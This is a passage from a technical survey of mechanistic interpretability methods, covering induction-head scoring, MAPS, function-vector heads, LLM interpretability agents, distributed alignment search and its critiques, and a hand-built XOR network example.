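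This short sequence is a flawed test because the right token is always two positions back. A head that attended two positions back in any text would score a perfect 1 without matching anything. Longer sequences make this coincidence much less likely, and varying the length would rule it out. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, four times in a row. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses 50 tokens twice, for which evenly spread attention would score only about 0.014.

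Small details of the inputs can also change a head's score. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before the repeated tokens because, without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text scored anomalously low.

### Copying, and how much the definition captures

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show what the head writes. To calculate the copying score, Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens and measure how the head's own output changes each token's logit. They subtract the average change, set negative values to zero, and compare the increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sequence. The score ranges from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token.

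An induction head needs to score well on both prefix matching and copying, but *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only prefix matching, on the grounds that less relevant heads also tend to copy. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. Olsson and colleagues likewise found a continuum of scores, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for what counts as an induction head.

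A more demanding test replaces the head's attention with the pattern that the definition predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in two-layer models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head causes. For an induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution came from attention that the definition leaves out.

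### Scoring a head from its weights

In small models, Olsson and colleagues checked their copying score against the head's value and output weights. These weights can be expressed as a matrix of effects on token logits, whose eigenvalues indicate whether attending to a token tends to raise or lower that token's own logit. The copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue measure. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calculates its copying score directly from the eigenvalues.

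Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend this idea from copying to any relation between pairs of tokens. Their method, MAPS, turns each head into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

M = E · W_VO · U

Here E converts tokens into vectors, W_VO is the product of the head's value and output weights, and U converts vectors into logits. The row for "France" estimates how much the head raises each token's logit when it attends to "France". (For every model except Llama 3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva first pass the token vectors through the model's first feed-forward layer. They left this step out for the 70B model because the results were better without it.)

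To test for a relation, the researcher lists pairs of tokens that have it, such as France and Paris. The score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k highest values in the first token's row. Consider part of a made-up table:

| | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Egypt | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Chile | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With k = 1, the head gets France and Egypt right but gives Paris for Chile, so its score is 2/3. With k = 2, its score is 1. Elhelo and Geva mostly use k = 10, or 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger. They say a head implements a relation if its score reaches 15%. Running the same test on −M finds heads that suppress the right answer.

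They searched six models for 20 relations, including word to first letter, adjective to comparative and English to French. By their criterion, 60 heads in GPT-2 XL and 31 in Pythia 12B map countries to capitals. For comparison, they drew random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix met the criterion for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

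Comparing a head with random matrices does not rule out a simpler function, though. A head that promoted the same ten capitals for every country would pass, because it would get 10 of the 43 pairs used for GPT-2 XL right, or 23%. In the Llama models, with k at 25 and 45 pairs, it could reach 56%. A better control would pair each country with another country's capital, because a head like this would score just as well on the wrong pairs. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 97% on the real pairs, which is too high for a fixed list of capitals.

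### From the table to the model's behaviour

The table leaves out the query and key weights, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a country, but not whether the head ever does. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the MAPS scores with the heads' actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". Across the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

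They then removed heads and measured how well the models answered questions that require each relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy before | After removing top MAPS heads | After removing random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing top MAPS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
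| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The result for capitals is unusually clean. Removing the comparative heads also damaged other tasks, so those heads evidently do other things as well. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but they still exceeded both comparisons for nine of 11 relations.

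The experiment is better evidence for the ranking of heads than for the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order from the highest score down, up to 150 in most models, and stopped early only if accuracy reached zero. The removed heads can therefore include many that score below the threshold.

MAPS also found every head that two earlier studies of GPT-2 had identified as moving names or capitals, along with 25 similar heads in GPT-2 Small that those studies did not include. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the additional heads may matter for other tasks. A head can have the weights for a role without contributing to a particular behaviour.

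### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt show how large this gap can be for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its prompt to make better predictions. Their causal evidence came from small models, and their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) added further correlational evidence. It found that, in a 66-billion-parameter model, the heads that mattered little for the tasks tested also had low prefix-matching scores.

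The rival explanation involves function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small" and ends with "tall", so the right answer is "short". To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt:

1. average its output over many correct prompts for the task;
2. shuffle the answers in a prompt, giving pairs such as "hot, small" and "big, cold";
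3. run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much this raises the model's output for "short".

They calculated these scores on up to 37 tasks, with ten example pairs in each prompt, and compared them with induction scores in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap between the top 2% groups was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were around the same percentiles for the function-vector score.

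This correlation makes any experiment that removes heads harder to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, accuracy on tasks with a few examples (few-shot accuracy) fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

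The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the function-vector score measures something close to what the removal experiment tests. It measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures how closely a head's attention matches a pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt evaluated the removals on different tasks from those used to score the heads, but these were still few-shot tasks. The answer was also absent from the prompt, so the model could not have produced it by literal copying. A head that performs induction perfectly on repeated text may therefore contribute little to these tasks.

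Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, gives a different result. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Text often repeats names and phrases, which probably makes induction more useful for predicting it. Whether induction heads matter for "in-context learning" therefore depends partly on which behaviour the term means.

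A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so these heads may have mattered more early in training than at the end.

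### Language-model agents that propose roles

Testing the roles of attention heads one at a time is slow, and two studies from 2026 gave the work to language-model agents. In both, the agent starts with a circuit that researchers have already found and has to explain what its components do.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent can inspect attention patterns, translate a component's output into predicted tokens and swap activations between prompts. In each round, it proposes several hypotheses and designs experiments to distinguish them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

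Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits from published studies, using GPT-5 to match its descriptions to the published ones. The agent's agreement with the researchers was fairly high but rarely perfect. However, Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and described each component in one attempt, so the agreement is weak evidence that the agent's own experiments helped.

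Memorisation is one possible reason. One of the circuits handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". Claude could list this circuit's heads, with their layer and head numbers and their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. In other cases, Claude could guess plausible roles from the task alone.

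Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to test whether Claude used the real results at all. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain Claude's accuracy. When the share was smaller, accuracy hardly fell, either because Claude relied on memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

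The published roles are not always right either. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

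They therefore tried an evaluation that does not need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measured this effect for every pair of heads in five circuits, then calculated whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The score tests only the grouping, so two interchangeable heads with the same wrong description would still score well.

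Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid published circuits for most of their evaluation. They use 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the roles of all 163 components are known. For example, one network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A feed-forward layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the component to one of five categories and describes its role in words. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

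| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category results are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention components, the same as the total for the "aggregator" and "router" categories, and 120 feed-forward components, the same as the total for the other three categories. If the categories do divide by component type, labelling every attention component an aggregator and every feed-forward component a "mapper" (the most common category for each type) would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as Qwen. The role descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only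 0.59 on them.

An agent can give a correct answer without testing anything. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Removing the testing stage from HyVE lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

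Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. They used their own interventions to determine each component's reference role, and three people rated the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best description scores on the small networks, got seven wrong. It often described a component as affecting the answer merely because information about the answer could be read from it.

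## Locating the variables of an equality algorithm by intervention

A search is less likely to confuse information that can be read from a network with information that influences its output if it uses interventions to choose the candidate, not just to check it afterwards. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched this way in a small network trained on a hierarchical equality task.

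The network receives four items, w, x, y and z. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The hypothesised algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results:

V₁ = (w = x)

V₂ = (y = z)

Output = (V₁ = V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the algorithm's causal variables, the intermediate values that the search tries to locate in the network.

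### One swap worked by hand

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons in the first layer holds V₁. To test this with an interchange intervention, they pick a base input, (A, A, B, C), and a source input, (D, E, F, F). They first work out what the algorithm would output if V₁ came from the source and everything else came from the base.

| | V₁ | V₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
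| Source (D, E, F, F) | False | True | False |
| Base with V₁ from the source | False | False | True |

They then run the network on the source and record the activations of the suspected neurons. Next, they run it on the base, overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values and run the later layers. If the network outputs "true", its output matches the algorithm's on this swap.

This pair of inputs is a good test because the answer to both is "false". Overwriting neurons that do nothing would leave the base's answer unchanged, and overwriting the whole layer would give the source's answer. The network can reach "true" only if it combines the source's first comparison with the base's second.

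Repeating the test with many bases and sources gives the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

A swap is much easier to pass if the source's first two items also match. V₁ then stays true and the answer should not change, so neurons that do nothing will pass. In the equality experiments, a useless candidate scores about 0.5.

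### Rotating a layer before swapping

Swapping whole neurons can fail even when a layer contains exactly the right variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

When only q is true in the base, the neurons are at (−0.34, 0.94). When both p and q are true in the source, they are at (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs "true". If h₁ held p, replacing h₁ with its source value would make the network output "true" as well. But the replacement gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

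The swap fails because each neuron mixes p and q. The weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20°, so rotating the layer's values back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal p and q exactly. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this point by 20° again sets the neurons to (0.60, 1.28). The network now outputs "true", matching the algorithm's output under the same swap.

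Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates, k, to give each causal variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply the layer's activation on each by an orthogonal matrix R. This rotates or reflects the activation without changing any distances.
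3. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Multiply by the transpose of R, which reverses the rotation, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many pairs of inputs. Only R changes, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In symbols, the edited activation is:

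h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_base + m ∘ Rh_source]

Here m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

R is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer so that part of the new description can match a causal variable. Alignment maps can also be non-linear, but non-linear maps can be flexible enough to match an algorithm to an untrained language model. To locate two variables at once, DAS gives each its own coordinates and its own source. Méloux and colleagues point out that this assumes different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, which may not be true of real networks.

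### Scores on the equality network

The equality network has three layers and represents each item as a random vector. It answered every test question correctly, including those about items that were not in its training data. The table gives the IIA in the first layer for three hypotheses. The only intermediate value is V₁ in the second hypothesis and the identity of the first item, w, in the third.

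| Search | V₁ and V₂ | V₁ only | Identity of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 2 coordinates per variable | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| DAS, 32 neurons, 16 coordinates per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
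| Unrotated neurons closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

DAS reached an IIA of 100% with eight coordinates each for V₁ and V₂, which together take up the entire layer. Two coordinates each were enough for 97%. The best IIA for the pair fell to 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, presumably because the network had begun to merge the two comparisons into an answer.

These are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the examples used to train the rotation. Overfitting probably made little difference, since there were 640,000 training examples and a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable angles.

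The brute-force baseline tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. It must have missed better groups, because its best score for the pair was below the 0.73 from the neurons closest to the DAS solution. There are 12,870 ways to give eight of the 16 neurons to V₁ and the other eight to V₂. Checking them all would probably have been feasible and would have shown more clearly how much the rotation adds.

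DAS can also miss a good solution. In the 16-neuron network, it reached an IIA of only 0.90 when it searched for V₁ alone with eight coordinates. The search for both variables had found a near-perfect set of eight coordinates for V₁, and assuming both searches used the same trained network, that solution was also available to the search for V₁ alone. A low IIA may therefore mean that gradient descent stopped at a poor solution.

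As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16 input numbers. A wide random layer apparently contains enough accidental structure for a search to exploit.

### Whether the layer computes the comparison

An IIA of 100% for V₁ does not by itself show that the layer has compared w with x. Replacing both w and x in the network's input would also give an IIA of 100%, because it replaces the relation between them.

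Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation, within the coordinates that DAS had assigned to V₁, to look for a smaller part that held only the identity of w. The resulting IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than chance, so the layer does not seem to store the two items separately. The coordinates may still hold more than a true-or-false value, such as how far apart the two item vectors are.

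The same check gave the opposite result in a language model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second. DAS found both variables in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%.

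This time, the part assigned to the relation between the words could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" there, and a later layer could work out how they were related. Although the IIA for the relation was perfect, the layer carried the relation without having computed it.

### Price comparisons in a 7-billion-parameter model

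DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. For a layer with thousands of numbers, trying every k would take thousands of training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns k.

It puts the rotated coordinates in order and learns the boundaries of the block to swap. During training, the entries of m can lie between 0 and 1. For coordinate i and a block from b₀ to b₁, they are:

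mᵢ = σ((i − b₀)/β) × σ((b₁ − i)/β)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the edges are. If b₀ is 0, b₁ is 10 and β is 2, coordinate 9 is about 62% from the source and coordinate 11 about 38%. Gradient descent can then adjust the boundary in small steps to improve the match. Training gradually lowers β, and once β reaches 0.1, coordinate 9 comes almost entirely from the source and coordinate 11 almost entirely from the base.

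Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt asks it to say "yes" only if an amount lies between two prices, and otherwise "no". They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

| Algorithm | Intermediate value | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
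| Left and Right Boundary | The same, plus whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | The price halfway between the two | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The pair of prices | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Suppose the base input is the question of whether $1 is between $2 and $6, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the amount is above the lower price. Under the Left Boundary algorithm, replacing the base's result for the lower-price comparison with the source's should change the base's answer to "yes", because $1 is still below $6.

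The first two algorithms fit far better. Their scores slightly exceed Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85, which can happen when a swap moves the model into a better state than it would have reached on its own. When the boundaries didn't shrink to nothing, each variable needed only 5–10% of the layer.

The poor score for Bracket Identity is weaker evidence against that hypothesis than the table suggests. Apart from one control token, Wu and colleagues searched only the tokens from the amount onwards. Alpaca must have information about the two prices at the earlier tokens where they appear. It could read the prices from there without ever combining them at the locations the researchers searched.

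The tests on new prompts are the most convincing part of the study. Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49, then applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the two-variable algorithm, the best IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also to 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The second drop was mainly in the last few layers, where the model prepares the specific word to output.

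The same tests exposed a false match in an untrained model. Searching the first layer of a randomly initialised model of the same size gave IIAs of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The search could also find directions that made this model favour "dog" or "give". But the IIA fell to zero on every new set of prompts and on another untrained model with different random weights.

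As with circuit probing, failing to find a variable is weaker evidence than finding one. In this case, the network might encode the variable in a highly non-linear way that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues also accept that even a description with an IIA of 100% may be only one of several correct ones.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a successful swap can create a route to the output that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

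(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

Output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, and swap along the direction halfway between the first two units. The base's activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source's is (5, 0, 5). The swap adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But the swap has used the change in h₁, which the output ignores, to activate h₂, which no real input activates.

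Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John from the previous section, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention heads pass this information through the residual stream. The feed-forward part (MLP) of layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

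They used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output of later weights. Many components read the residual stream, so there they defined this part using the three attention heads mainly responsible for retrieving the name. The first column of figures shows how much of GPT-2's average preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means GPT-2 came to prefer the wrong name, which was the aim of the swap.

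| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Predictions changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction shows the same pattern as the three-unit network. Intervening on it has a substantial effect, but replacing the entire MLP activation does not, and most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of name position, so they object to some of the results DAS can produce, not to the method as a whole.

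Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space therefore have no effect on its output, which leaves room for directions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction in most MLPs that sit between two components that communicate a variable.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will often include a component that those weights ignore.

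The reply supports this with the three-unit network, in which Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the place where the network really stores x. The output weights are 2 for h₂ and 1 for h₃, so the output stays the same when h₂ falls by 1 and h₃ rises by 2. Part of the h₃ direction lies along that combination. With this part removed, repeating the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects the direction that everyone agrees is right.

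However, that figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shorter length. Swapping along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. (A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the problem worse, but direct calculation shows the opposite.) Rescaling also restores the full effect of the dormant direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the example is a poor guide to how the test performs on GPT-2.

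Makelov and colleagues had warned that the three-unit example is artificial. Rotating its hidden layer can make the dormant direction look like the real one and vice versa. They argue that this is much less plausible in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also consider whether an MLP might contain two real representations of name position that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every such MLP would contain such a pair.

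In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They reproduced the main result, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but consider 4% a failure to find anything. They object that the preference measure can be misleading, since a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues argue that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

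The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 represents name position, but disagree about what the MLP result means. One experiment supports Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. They replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations, with an even stronger effect than the original. Finding such a direction can therefore hardly be evidence of what the trained MLP does.

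Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair may match only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as Makelov and colleagues had done for name position.

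The reply also mapped the name-position variable in more detail. The IIA was about 11% at the start of layer 8, 48% in the combined output of its attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer, so attention apparently adds most of the information there. No single head scored above zero, so a search of one head at a time would have missed the variable.

### Activations that no input produces

The swap in the three-unit network put the hidden units at (3, 2, 1), although real inputs only produce points of the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often produce activations unlike those from real inputs. It examines DAS, sparse autoencoders and a simpler method that shifts activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. It compares edited and natural activations using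 the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

The edited activations could diverge in this way even when the model's behaviour matched the prediction well, so a high IIA does not guarantee that the network was in a normal state. Divergence also doesn't prove that the search found the wrong place. In the three-unit network, swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, even though h₃ is the unit that normally carries the value to the output.

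The equality task allows a more direct check. If the swapped coordinates hold all the layer's information about the first pair, copying their values from the run on (D, E, F, F) into the run on (A, A, B, C) should give nearly the same activation as running the network on (D, E, B, C). A researcher could compare these two activations as well as the final answers.

### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

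An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret. The algorithm may describe the network well on most inputs, or it may be wrong but predict many of the network's answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by allowing different algorithms for different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and proposed several intermediate values. With 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 5 + 2 + 6 as the source, the hypotheses make different predictions:

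| Intermediate value | What the swap produces | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X, the first number | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12 |
| X + Y, the sum of the first two | 7 + 4 | 11 |
| X + Y + Z, the full sum | 13 | 13 |

The last hypothesis always does well if the searched part of the layer is large enough to transfer the whole answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it doesn't specify how the network adds.

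DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately in the first four layers, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, the separate numbers and the sums of two numbers all had partial scores, with X + Y scoring higher than the other two-number sums. The model therefore didn't seem to move from one step to the next at the same layer for every input.

To build a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues test each hypothesis on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps match the hypothesis, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each hypothesis, they rank the inputs by how well they score with the others, then add them to a group one at a time as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest. They assign inputs that fit none of the hypotheses to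 the trivial model.

Each combined model is measured by its faithfulness, which is the IIA within the groups, and its strength, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Requiring higher faithfulness generally lowers strength, but strength falls less when algorithms are combined.

In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". In layer 10, no single algorithm in the comparison covered more than half of the expressions with perfect faithfulness, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required faithfulness fell to 80%, every algorithm covered all the expressions, so the combinations had no advantage.

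Some of this improvement comes from how the method forms the groups. It groups inputs by which swaps succeeded, then measures faithfulness on the same swaps, ignoring those between inputs in different groups. Adding a second algorithm may cover some of the leftover inputs even if the matches are accidental. The method also gives no rule for deciding which algorithm applies to a new input. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rule based on the size of X, such as adding X and Y first when X is 3 or less. If the groups in a real network followed such a simple rule, a researcher could test it on inputs that weren't used to form them.

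## A small XOR network in which many locations score perfectly

Several hypotheses about a network can all have perfect IIA, so a perfect score may not identify which algorithm the network follows or where it is implemented. To measure how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to test every explanation of a given form. The networks learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

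### Two algorithms for XOR

There is more than one way to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT:

Algorithm 1: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Algorithm 2: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both give the right answer on all four inputs, but their intermediate values differ:

| Input (a, b) | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
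| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithm 1 computes the same intermediate values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so they don't show which input was 1. Algorithm 2 computes the same intermediate values for (0, 0) as for (1, 1), so they don't show whether the inputs were both 0 or both 1. So neither algorithm's pair of values determines the other's.

A single network can still match both algorithms perfectly. The following example was built by hand for illustration and is not one of the study's trained networks. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

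First layer: p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Second layer: s = ReLU(p + q + r), t = ReLU(r)

Output: 1 if s − t is above 0.5, otherwise 0

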